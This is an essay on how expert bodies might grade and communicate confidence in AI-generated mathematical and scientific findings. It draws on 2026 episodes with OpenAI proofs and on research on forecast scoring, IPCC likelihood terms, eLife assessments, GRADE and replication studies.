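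The next day the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI had released the results on the recommendation of its advisory group, and named Gowers and Witten. AGMAI had recommended releasing results as soon as possible, but it had also asked the company to stop producing them in this way, and it had endorsed none of them. Aaronson cautioned that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs, but a reader of his first sentences could easily have assumed that two famous mathematicians endorsed the collection. The same day, the Association for Human Mathematics objected in a statement (AHM, 2026) that OpenAI claimed to derive its legitimacy from AGMAI.

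On 25 October, AGMAI advised companies not to choose in advance which mathematicians would receive results and present them to the community, according to the Czech site SMARTmania. Its reasons were unequal access, borrowed reputation and biased selection. A day later, OpenAI announced results in mathematics, computer science and physics. It had arranged expert groups beforehand for the computer science and physics results.

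The computer science result concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula of a certain form. The exponential time hypothesis is that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the size of the formula. OpenAI claimed to have a faster algorithm. Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, agreed to help organize a review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted it.

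The three explained their position to colleagues in *Message to the TCS Community on ETH* because their names might appear with the release. They wrote that nobody should take their participation as certification, and they asked OpenAI for all the raw data, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. OpenAI agreed to publish the data and fund a conference. Williams said that the reviewers were not paid and had not signed a confidentiality agreement, SMARTmania reports. In the letter, the three also asked who should see AI results early, how to credit the people who check and explain them, and how to support students.

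The reviewers were still organizing their work when they spoke to AFP that week, and Paturi said a company's announcement could not substitute for the community's assessment. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that Lean had already accepted a formal version of the proof, with a slightly weaker time bound than the paper's. The weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis, so a body could reasonably grade the refutation higher than the paper's exact bound. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that Anthropic announced a nearly identical proof within hours, also checked in Lean, but that no human had yet analysed all the material.

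The physicists went further and reached a verdict on OpenAI's claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, exists as rigorous mathematics. A committee of five led by the Nobel laureate David Gross received the 1,147-page proof and at first kept it private. The members "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

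On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were checking whether the definitions in the Lean version matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. A week later they said they were satisfied. They published the formal version, about a million lines of code, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the prose proof, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports.

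Their fourth statement, of 25 November, explains that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as a test of its claim was a bit too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The physicists devised stronger tests, which the submission passed, but they also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work. Douglas and colleagues then released all the remaining material, labelled each item as unassessed, listed the problems they knew of, and stated that the release was not an endorsement.

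The committee endorsed a formal theorem while admitting that it didn't fully understand the prose proof, and it gave no verdict on the rest. This is good evidence that experts can responsibly endorse part of an AI finding, but they need to understand the statement they endorse. If the committee had relied on Lean's acceptance of the first theorem, it would have endorsed more than that theorem established. To catch the gap, the committee had to understand the statement and its definitions, but not all 1,147 pages of the argument.

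OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes proof also needs separate verdicts on the theorem and the paper. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the proof's Lean version doesn't match the accompanying paper, the Hindustan Times article reports. But Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution.

The month of secrecy is harder to defend. The blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* argues that the secrecy let misleading claims stand unchallenged, because OpenAI had already publicized the result. For example, the company claimed "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particle physics, but the post objects that the construction has no Higgs field, an essential part of that theory. The committee's verdict had also led some to believe that the pure Yang–Mills result solves half of the Millennium Prize problem, which the post disputes.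 AGMAI also called for the immediate release of the details, according to *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, an earlier post on the same blog.

The committee compared its hold to the few days that a preprint server's moderators take to examine new submissions. But as a commenter on the blog pointed out, moderators don't publicize a paper's claims while they hold it back. A short hold makes sense if the claim also stays private. Once a company has announced its result, the committee would do better to release the material immediately, labeled "unassessed", as it eventually did. The committee also conceded that physicists should settle the policy in an open discussion, since a group should not set the rules it applies.

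### Incentives that distort grades

The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) reports that the Leiden Declaration refers to developers' "strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products can do. The people who grade findings have incentives of their own, which forecasters, auditors and credit-rating agencies have long faced.

A body that grades findings may grade too cautiously to avoid blame. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that when the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. The channel admitted that it exaggerated small chances on purpose. People who get soaked blame the forecaster, while people who carry an umbrella for nothing rarely do. A panel that grades proofs faces a similar imbalance, because an endorsed theorem that fails will embarrass it much more than a true theorem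 graded too low.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier had proposed a remedy in 1950. For each forecast, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and square it. A lower score is better. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 5% and says so expects a score of

0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475.

If the forecaster says 20% instead, the expected score is

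0.05 × 0.8² + 0.95 × 0.2² = 0.07.

Under Brier's scoring method, which meteorologists have long used, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. This only changes their behaviour if they care more about the score than about angry viewers, and the Weather Channel evidently didn't. A confidence statement about an AI proof also can't be scored until somebody settles whether the proof is right.

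In *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000), Clive Lennox used a statistical model to estimate what audit opinions British companies would have received if they had kept the auditors they dismissed, or dismissed the ones they kept. He found that they would have received unfavourable opinions more often. The result depends on the model, since nobody can observe those opinions, but it fits the common suspicion that companies choose auditors partly for leniency.

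American regulators responded by requiring a listed company that changes auditors to report recent disagreements with the old one and to ask it for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. The mathematician Terence Tao sees a related problem in AI research. Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026) reports that he told The Observer that Anthropic pays mathematicians to formalise and write up its models' solutions, and so chooses who writes the paper. An endorsing body could require a developer to name every other body it had approached about the same finding and to publish any grades it received.

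Companies that sell bonds usually choose and pay the agency that rates them, which gives agencies a reason to inflate ratings. Before the financial crisis of 2008, a bank selling a package of mortgages could take its business to a more generous agency. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report. Incentives were only part of the cause, since the agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

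One American remedy was to require sellers of such securities to give other agencies the same data they give the agency they hire, so that a rival can publish its own rating. This reduces secrecy, but the seller still picks and pays the first agency.

A more thorough remedy did well in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). The auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the effect of each is unclear.

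OpenAI and Anthropic have each pledged $5 million to a fund at the Simons Foundation, which supports mathematical research. Infobae reports that the fund gives researchers access to the companies' models. A body that endorses AI findings could use a similar fund to pay reviewers, with the foundation choosing them and a second reviewer rechecking a random sample of their grades.

**Dropping the qualifier.** In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing these problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The researchers involved deleted most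 of their posts and admitted the mistake.

The reviewers of the exponential time hypothesis tried to prevent such a mistake by publishing their disclaimer themselves. Both Enter.co and SMARTmania repeated it, which is encouraging, but these are only two reports. In its article, Mint included the physicists' admission that they didn't fully understand the Yang–Mills proof, but it wrote in the headline, without any qualifier, that AI had proved the theory trustworthy.

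## Whether readers take a grade as it was meant

Readers can also misunderstand a qualifier that reaches them intact. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested this with the IPCC's likelihood terms. They asked 223 people from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and say what probability its authors had in mind. Some participants saw only the terms, and others could also click a button to open the IPCC's table of definitions. The rest saw a probability range printed beside each term, either the IPCC's own or a narrower one within it.

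Without printed ranges, about 53% of the estimates fell outside the IPCC's range for the word, always towards the middle of the scale. With printed ranges, 41% fell outside it.

| Term | IPCC's range | Median estimate, word alone or with the separate table | Median estimate, range printed beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
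| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When no range was printed, adding "very" to "unlikely" did not change readers' median estimate. The test sentences may partly explain this. To balance the design, the researchers reworded some of them in a way that created double negatives, such as a claim that cyclones were unlikely not to become more intense. A reader who overlooks one of the negatives will give far too high a number.

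The separate table helped only a little. People were asked for the lowest and highest probability the authors could have meant by "very likely". Only 6% of those with the table gave a range entirely above 90%, compared with 3% of those without it. This is a strict test, since someone who answered "88 to 99%" would fail it.

### The same test in 24 countries

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger study, which Budescu and three co-authors published in 2014 and which drew almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people again took the terms to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that, on average, 27% of the estimates matched the IPCC's definitions when people had only a link to the table, and 40% did when the range appeared beside the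 word. People opened the link only one time in eight.

Most readers took "very likely" to mean about 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. They saw about a 30% chance that the finding was wrong, at least three times what the IPCC meant.

Oddly, 60% of the estimates fell outside a range printed in the same sentence. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporting for the news site SciDev.Net, that some people may have let their own opinion of the event affect their answers. If so, better wording can correct only part of the error. A mathematician who has long believed a conjecture false may read "90–95% likely to be proved" and still put the chance at 60%.

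An IPCC author, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no reason to change the terms. He told SciDev.Net that policymakers from 195 countries had understood them and that none had raised a serious objection. But a lack of complaints is weak evidence of understanding, because people who misread a word usually don't realize it. Budescu and a colleague called this an "illusion of communication" in 1985.

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 924 people and the American intelligence agencies' scale, whose ranges don't overlap one another. They scored each reader by how much their range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, so the reader scores 53%. The average score was 32% for people who saw only the words and 66% for those who also saw the range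 in brackets. A link to a table and a pop-up that appeared under the mouse pointer helped much less. In a pilot, only 4 of 12 people had noticed the pop-up.

These experiments may slightly overstate how well the printed range works in practice, because the researchers asked people for a number and, in the best condition, had just shown them one. A doctor who can repeat "66–90%" may still prescribe as if the drug were certain to work.

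A body could also change the definitions to fit its readers. Budescu and other colleagues asked Americans what numbers they gave the four terms in daily life, set new boundaries from their replies and applied them to the answers of British and Australian participants. About 40% of those answers matched the new boundaries, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. The drawback for the IPCC is that "very likely" would mean something weaker in its next report than in its last. A new body that grades AI findings has no old reports to contradict, so it could choose its boundaries this way from the start.

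No set of boundaries will suit everyone. *Lost in translation*, a comparison of Chinese and British readers, found that the Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's definitions and varied more from person to person. In *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of medical studies, "very likely" averaged 84%, compared with the 70% that readers typically gave it in the climate sentences.

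The order of the word and the number also matters. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment that compared "unlikely (20% chance)" with "20% chance (unlikely)". When the word came first, people tended to pick outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it. When the number came first, their answers fell about evenly on both sides of the correct one. A body that prints both should probably put the number first.

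### Likelihood words that change how the evidence looks

The IPCC keeps likelihood separate from the quality of the evidence, but readers may infer one from the other. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues compared "unlikely" with phrases such as "there is a small possibility" in eight experiments with 4,150 people (*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*). "Unlikely" conveys a similar probability to those phrases, but it makes people think of reasons why something won't happen, and speakers often use it to contradict somebody.

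In one experiment, 481 British residents read a scientist's forecast that used either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". On average, they took "unlikely" to mean a 24% chance and "a small possibility" to mean 19%. Yet 48% of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues, compared with 22% of those who read "a small possibility". The participants also used a graph of climate projections to complete a sentence about sea-level rise. When the sentence used "unlikely", 60% chose a rise that none of the models had produced, compared with 11% when it used "a small possibility".

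Another experiment put the phrases into newspaper headlines. For a forecast about temperature, people thought far fewer scientists would agree with the "unlikely" version (a difference of 1.17 standard deviations) and judged its evidence weaker (by 0.77 standard deviations). For a forecast about rainfall, the difference in perceived agreement was only 0.21, and the difference in perceived evidence was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the subject, and it may not be as large for a theorem as for the temperature forecast. A later experiment found that a plain "10–33%" performed about as well as "a small probability", which is another reason to use numbers.

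A body that calls a proof "unlikely to contain a fatal error" may therefore make readers think that some expert believes it contains one. Giving "a 5% chance of a fatal error" instead would probably avoid this.

Specialists also mix the confidence and likelihood scales. Astrid Kause and colleagues surveyed IPCC authors from different disciplines in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (2022). Respondents gave wider probability ranges when a likelihood term came with "medium confidence" than when it came with "high confidence". The 2010 guidance gives each term the same range whatever the confidence level, though the respondents' reading is a natural one. Their confidence also depended more on the evidence than on agreement. Physical scientists knew the guidance better than the others and followed it more often.

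Bad sentence structure can also make a grade unclear. Future Earth's 2014 commentary *Medium confusion* quotes a sentence in which the IPCC wrote that the temperatures that would trigger tipping points are uncertain, but that the risk of crossing them rises with warming. The sentence ends with "(medium confidence)", and a reader can't tell whether this covers the whole sentence or only the rising risk. The IPCC could have split the sentence in two and graded each part separately.

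### eLife's words for significance and evidence

The life-sciences journal eLife uses a scale of set words instead of probabilities. In October 2022 it announced that it would stop accepting or rejecting papers after peer review. *How and why eLife selects papers for peer review* explains that editors still choose which papers to send to reviewers. The journal publishes every reviewed paper with the reviews and a short assessment, which uses the set words to rate the significance of the findings and the strength of the evidence. *Investigating Changes in Common Vocabulary Terms in eLife Assessments Across Versions*, by Adamson and Collings, says that editors and reviewers write a new assessment for each revision. Reassessing each revision would suit AI manuscripts that developers keep correcting.

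Hardwicke, Schiavone and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical appraisal of eLife's assessment vocabulary*, tested whether readers understand the words. They recruited 301 people online, nearly all with doctorates, to read one-sentence descriptions of imaginary studies and rate each study's significance or evidence from 0 to 100. The table lists eLife's words from highest to lowest, with their median ratings.

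| Scale | Word | Meaning, shortened | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance | Landmark | Profound implications and wide influence | 94 |
| | Fundamental | Substantially advances a major question | 83 |
| | Important | Matters beyond one subfield | 72 |
| | Valuable | Matters within a subfield | 70 |
| | Useful | Narrow importance and scope | 60 |
| Evidence | Exceptional | Sets a new standard for the field | 95 |
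| | Compelling | More rigorous than the current state of the art | 80 |
| | Convincing | In line with the current state of the art | 75 |
| | Solid | Supports the claims, with minor weaknesses | 74 |
| | Incomplete | Supports the main claims only partly | 20 |
| | Inadequate | Does not support the main claims | 10 |

The medians follow the order eLife intended, but most individual readers' orderings do not. Only 20% of readers put all five words for significance in the right order, and 15% did so for the six words for evidence. Nearly as many had the evidence words right except that they swapped "convincing" and "solid". Random guessing would produce the right order once in 120 tries for five words and once in 720 for six, so readers had some idea of the scale. Most made only one or two mistakes.

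The ratings also have a large gap, with no word between "solid" at 74 and "incomplete" at 20. An editor who thinks the evidence supports about half of a paper's claims will probably choose "incomplete", which readers take as close to a condemnation.

Hardwicke and colleagues also tested their own scale, from "very strong support" through "moderate support" to "very weak support", with a matching one for importance. This time 67% of participants ranked the words for evidence correctly and 62% those for importance. The improvement is large but not surprising, because anyone who knows English can put "very strong" above "strong". The experiment doesn't show that readers know what a study must do to earn "strong support", which eLife at least tries to explain in its definitions. Ordinary readers may also do worse on both scales than these participants, because the researchers excluded the 156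 of 461 respondents who failed an attention check.

eLife's sample assessments show that editors can blur a scale too. One praises "solid and validated methodology", although "validated" belongs to the definition of "convincing", the next grade up. Another calls a method "highly compelling", a grade that doesn't exist. A body that wants readers to learn its scale should not let its own staff decorate the terms.

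A third sample describes a "fundamental discovery" in cell biology whose functional analyses are "inadequate". A press office might be tempted to quote only "fundamental". With similar grades, an AI company could truthfully announce that a journal had called its proof "fundamental".

### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

An endorsing body seems to lose little of its readers' trust when it gives a numerical range for its uncertainty, perhaps because the range shows that somebody has worked out how wrong the figure could be. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, for *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). Some people saw only a figure, on a subject such as unemployment, some saw it with a numerical range, and others read that it could be somewhat higher or lower.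 People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was described in words.

A statement that the evidence is poor has a clearer effect. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19* (2021), Claudia Schneider and colleagues showed 2,140 Americans a graphic on how well eye protection prevents the spread of covid-19. People told that the quality of the evidence was "low" trusted the information less than people told nothing about quality, by a quarter of a standard deviation, and thought eye protection less effective, by about a fifth. Those told it was "high" reacted much like those told nothing about quality.

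An honest grade should cause this loss of trust. The more worrying result is that people treated ungraded evidence as if it were good. If readers do the same with AI findings, they will assume an unread proof is good when a body declines to grade it, and OpenAI's general warning about its 722 manuscripts may not correct them. Mathematicians are probably more suspicious of an ungraded proof than the public is of a health graphic, but journalists and investors may not be.

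Research on auditors' statements is less clear. In *Assurance of Sustainability Reports* (2009), Kristy Hodge, Nava Subramaniam and Jenny Stewart found that readers had more confidence in a company's sustainability report when reasonable assurance came from a large accounting firm than when it came from a specialist consultancy. An academy and a start-up that publish the same grade for an AI finding should therefore expect readers to treat it differently, even if both did the same checks.

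Some of the evidence on qualified audit opinions comes from share prices. *Qualified Audit Opinions and Stock Prices* (1984), by Peter Dodd and colleagues, found little sign that prices reacted when American companies disclosed opinions "subject to" some major uncertainty, a form of qualification that auditors used at the time. Two years later, three of the same researchers found that prices fell when the news media reported such opinions. Investors may have overlooked the qualification until a journalist pointed it out, or journalists may have picked the most alarming cases. Either way, we can tell from prices that investors reacted, but not whether they understood what the auditor had excluded.

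### Confidence in an AI system's answers

People judge AI answers partly by features that have little to do with correctness. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues gave people a language model's answers to test questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from its internal probabilities. With the model's usual explanations, people overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no better.

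The researchers then changed the explanations so that the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Readers' estimates came closer to that confidence, and readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Newer models may know more, but readers will probably still be impressed by length. This is a concern with machine-written proofs that run to hundreds of pages.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 participants answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers opened with first-person doubt, people agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly. An impersonal opening, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

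In both studies, the doubt was part of the AI system's own answer. An outside body's grade may work differently, because readers have an opinion of the body as well as of the system. To test this directly, researchers could show people the same AI-written medical summaries, some containing serious errors, with no grade, a grade from the developer, or the same grade from an academy. The academy's low grades would be useful if they made people rely less on the faulty summaries and no less on the sound ones. If people relied less on all the summaries, the grades would only have made them more cautious overall.

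### Wording the two invented grades

For the drug, the panel could publish a range with the number first. Its earlier figure of about 90% assumed a 20% chance of ruinous extraction errors. With a 30% chance, the figure would be about 85%, so the panel could write:

> There is an 85–90% chance (likely) that this drug lowers deaths. We rechecked the figures from three of the 12 trials.

The experiments support the printed range and, more tentatively, the position of the number. They don't show whether readers would treat the two sentences as separate or lower the 85–90% again because of the nine unchecked trials, which the panel has already taken into account. Kause's experts suggest that some readers would lower it. The panel could prevent this by adding "this figure allows for possible errors in the other nine".

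For the unread proof, the body might write only that Lean accepts the formal version and that no mathematician has read the manuscript. None of these experiments tested a plain list of checks like this. Many readers have never heard of Lean and may take "accepts" to mean that the conjecture is settled, so the body should first test the wording on a few dozen of them. Hardwicke and colleagues suggest printing the whole scale with the chosen grade highlighted, which would be just as easy to test.

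The experiments also don't show whether journalists keep a grade when they quote a finding. Juanchich and colleagues tested headlines that contained the qualifier, so they couldn't measure how often editors would cut it. Until someone measures this, an endorsing body can at least word its grades so that they are harder to remove. A journalist can turn "The drug lowers deaths (moderate certainty)" into an unqualified claim by deleting the words in brackets, but would have to rewrite "There is an 85–90% chance that this drug lowers deaths".

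## Whether graders agree and higher grades prove right more often

A reader who understands "85–90%" exactly as the panel meant it gains little if the number is wrong. A scale can fail because two panels would grade the same finding differently, or because findings with high grades turn out wrong as often as findings with low ones.

Agreement is easier to test than accuracy, because it takes two panels grading the same evidence, while testing accuracy requires waiting until the truth is known. But panels can agree without being accurate. If every panel rated all small studies "low", the panels would agree perfectly on them, even if small studies held up as well as large ones.

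Bodies that publish probabilities can measure accuracy with the Brier score, averaged over many findings. Suppose a body labels 20 findings 95% likely to be true, and 16 hold. Its score is

(16 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.95²) / 20 = 0.1825.

If it had labelled them all 80%, it would have scored

(16 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.8²) / 20 = 0.16.

Lower Brier scores are better, and a body that gives every finding a 50% chance scores 0.25. Bad luck is a poor explanation for the failures among the 20 findings labeled 95%. If each had an independent 95% chance of holding, four or more would fail less than 2% of the time.

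The 80% label is perfectly calibrated here, but it doesn't separate the 16 findings that hold from the four that don't. Suppose a rival body labels ten of the findings 95%, all of which hold, and the other ten 65%, of which six hold. Both of its labels are five points off, but it gets a better score, 0.1225, because it has partly sorted the findings, an ability forecasters call *discrimination*.

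GRADE's levels and the IPCC's confidence levels have no probabilities attached, so researchers would have to invent some to calculate a Brier score. They can still check whether findings with higher grades hold up more often.

### How often graders agree

Raw agreement overstates how consistent graders are, because some of it happens by chance. If two people each rate 80% of findings "high" and the rest "low" at random, they will agree 68% of the time. Researchers therefore use coefficients such as *kappa*, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If the same two people agreed 84% of the time, their kappa would be 0.5, because 84% is halfway between 68% and 100%.

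Reem Mustafa and colleagues tested GRADE in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence of quantitative evidence syntheses* (2013). After two training exercises, 10 students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE working group rated the evidence for 16 outcomes. They first gave a general impression and then applied GRADE's criteria. On a reliability scale that also tops out at 1, two raters scored:

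| | General impression | With GRADE |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| GRADE working group members | 0.27 | 0.72 |

With four raters, the figures for GRADE rose to 0.84 and 0.79. Pairs who discussed their ratings and submitted a joint one did no better than individuals.

The students' result is more encouraging because they hadn't helped to develop GRADE, yet they agreed with each other almost as well as the people who had. This suggests that explicit criteria account for much of the agreement. But all the raters had just been trained, and panels in the field are often less prepared.

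Lisa Hartling and colleagues found much lower agreement in *From the trenches* (2012), where two reviewers independently applied GRADE to three systematic reviews. Kappa for the overall rating was 0.44 in one review and 0.18 in another. Hartling's team could not calculate it for the third, where the two reviewers agreed on 58% of the overall ratings. The reviewers had the most trouble with imprecision, with kappas of about 0.2 in all three reviews, because they found it hard to decide how much data was enough and which threshold mattered. Core GRADE now has clearer rules on both points, so agreement may have improved since.

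The two studies used different coefficients and material, so 0.72 and 0.18 aren't directly comparable. But they are far enough apart that a body can't assume its graders will agree just because it uses a respected scheme. It could have two teams separately grade the same sample of findings and publish how often their grades matched.

The evidence on the IPCC is less direct. Janzwood counted the uncertainty terms in three special reports, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the ocean and cryosphere, and interviewed authors about how they had used the terms. The special reports continued a trend from earlier reports of relying increasingly on confidence terms. The interviews showed that authors were still confused about the scales.

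Counts and interviews can't show how often two author teams would give a finding the same grade. But this kind of confusion makes disagreement likely. If one author uses "high confidence" for strong evidence and another uses it for a high probability, their grades will differ even when they read the literature the same way.

### Whether higher grades hold up more often

GRADE does worse on accuracy than on agreement. Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues tested a version used by American evidence centres in *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades for the stability of effect estimates was low* (2016). They took Cochrane reviews with top-graded evidence and prepared 160 documents presenting evidence of varying quality on the same questions. Professional reviewers graded each document, and the researchers checked whether its estimate agreed with the Cochrane review's.

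The grades barely predicted which estimates would stay stable. The researchers measured this with the *C-index*, the chance that a stable estimate has a higher grade than an unstable one, counting ties as half. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect scale 1. GRADE scored between 0.56 and 0.58, depending on how they defined stability. Estimates with high grades changed more often than respondents to an international survey expected, and those with low grades changed less often.

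The study's design may make low grades look too harsh because it included only questions on which researchers eventually gathered excellent evidence. They may have abandoned other treatments after weak early results. An estimate can also remain stable for decades and still be wrong if every trial has the same flaw. Still, people usually take a panel's "high certainty" to mean that the estimate will last, and this study is the best direct test of whether it does.

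Intelligence analysts have a better record. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. Calibration and discrimination were both very good, and senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. The analysts erred mainly by being underconfident, especially on harder forecasts and on those that mattered more to policymakers.

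That pattern fits the Weather Channel's incentive to avoid blame, though it could also reflect honest caution. Underconfidence is fairly easy to correct. If events that analysts call 75% likely happen 90% of the time, their agency can report 90% instead. Mandel and Barnes found that such recalibration removed much of the problem. Recalibration can't fix a scale with poor discrimination, because relabelling "high" and "low" doesn't help if judgments in both groups prove right equally often.

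Auditors' warnings that a company may fail show why a body should publish two error rates. Auditors add a *going-concern warning* to their report when they have substantial doubt that a company can stay in business, usually over the following year. Elizabeth Carson and colleagues reviewed the research in *Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty* (2013). Roughly 80–90% of American companies with a warning did not fail in the next year, and roughly 40–50% of American companies that went bankrupt had received no warning in their last report.

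The warnings can still be informative even though both figures look bad. Suppose auditors warn 400 of 4,000 companies, and 60 of the 400 fail, as do 40 of the other 3,600. Then 85% of the warned companies survive, and auditors miss 40% of the failures. Yet a company with a warning is about 13 times as likely to fail as one without (15% against 1.1%). A company's survival also doesn't prove its auditor wrong, since "substantial doubt" is weaker than a prediction of failure. And a warning can frighten lenders, so warnings may partly cause some failures.

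To calculate both rates, researchers have to follow the companies that received no warning as well as those that did. A body that grades AI findings would also have to check a sample of its low-graded ones. Otherwise it could count its mistaken endorsements but not the true theorems it had discouraged readers from trusting.

IPCC confidence levels are harder to score than any of these. They aren't probabilities, so there is no set share of "high confidence" findings that should prove right. Many findings are about the end of the century, or about emissions that may never occur. Often the closest thing to an outcome is the next assessment, which draws on much of the same literature.

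It can be hard to check whether a graded finding was right. In 2013 the IPCC gave a likely range for climate sensitivity of 1.5–4.5°C, which its 2021 report narrowed to 2.5–4°C. The new range is consistent with the old one, but nobody has observed the true value. One could count how often later reports reverse "high confidence" findings compared with "medium confidence" ones, though authors rarely repeat a finding in the same words. A new body can avoid some of this difficulty by naming in advance what evidence would show whether each graded finding was right, such as a recheck of the other nine drug trials.

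### A credit score for published studies

The largest recent test of confidence in published research is SCORE, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. SCORE began in 2019 and grew to 865 researchers, according to The New York Times (2026). Adam Russell, then a manager at the agency, wanted something like a credit score that officials could use to judge which studies they could base a policy on. The researchers analysed 3,900 social-science papers from 2009 to 2018 and tested smaller sets of them in several ways.

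| Test | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the study with new participants or new data | 164 studies | About half gave the original result |
| Rerun the original code on the original data | 143 papers | 9% gave completely different results, and 14% only roughly the same |
| Analyse the original data with other methods | 100 papers, at least five teams each | All five teams roughly matched the original in about 57% |
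| Ask experts to predict the replications | 132 replications | About three-quarters of predictions were right |

Being right three-quarters of the time is clearly better than guessing. If about half of the 132 studies replicated, as in the larger set, someone who always predicted failure would be right about half the time. But how useful such experts are depends on how sure they claim to be. A person who is right 75% of the time and says "75%" each time has a Brier score of 0.1875. If the same person says "95%" each time, the score is 0.2275, not much better than the 0.25 someone would get by always saying "50%".

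The AI systems did worse. Brian Nosek, a leader of the project, told The New York Times that they were picking up some signal but would have to become much more accurate before anyone could use them alone. The programme is several years old, and newer models may do better, but showing this would require studies whose replications the models haven't seen.

SCORE also shows how much a track record depends on the definition of success. A study can pass when someone reruns its code but fail when it is repeated with new participants. A replication can also itself be wrong. A body that reports "80% of our high-graded findings held" should therefore say which test they passed. In the invented drug case, an accurate recheck of the 12 trials would support the extraction, but only new trials could replicate the effect.

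### Ten proofs and a "high chance of being correct"

For AI-written proofs, there is one small test of a graded claim. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten research questions in *First Proof* (2026). They had already answered the questions but kept the answers off the internet, and they gave everyone about a week to try the questions with AI. They warned that ten questions were too few for a benchmark, and they had not set a formal grading scheme.

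The organizers had themselves tried AI systems on the ten questions. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the systems produced confident proofs for all ten, and two were correct. If a reader had given each proof a 95% chance of being correct, the Brier score would have been 0.7225, nearly three times the 0.25 from always saying 50% (lower is better).

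OpenAI was more selective. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that at least six of its ten proofs had "a high chance of being correct". He listed problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, as quoted in The Sociable. By 20 February the company had dropped problem 2 because the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis had convinced it that the proof was incorrect (OpenAI, *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). It still gave the other five a high chance of being correct.

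Only the claim about six is much use as a forecast, because OpenAI had seen the official solutions by the time it cut the list to five. The claim about six also drew on feedback from outside experts, so it tests their judgement as well as OpenAI's. OpenAI acknowledged that staff suggested which strategies to retry and sometimes picked the best of several attempts, so the result is a poor measure of what the model could do alone.

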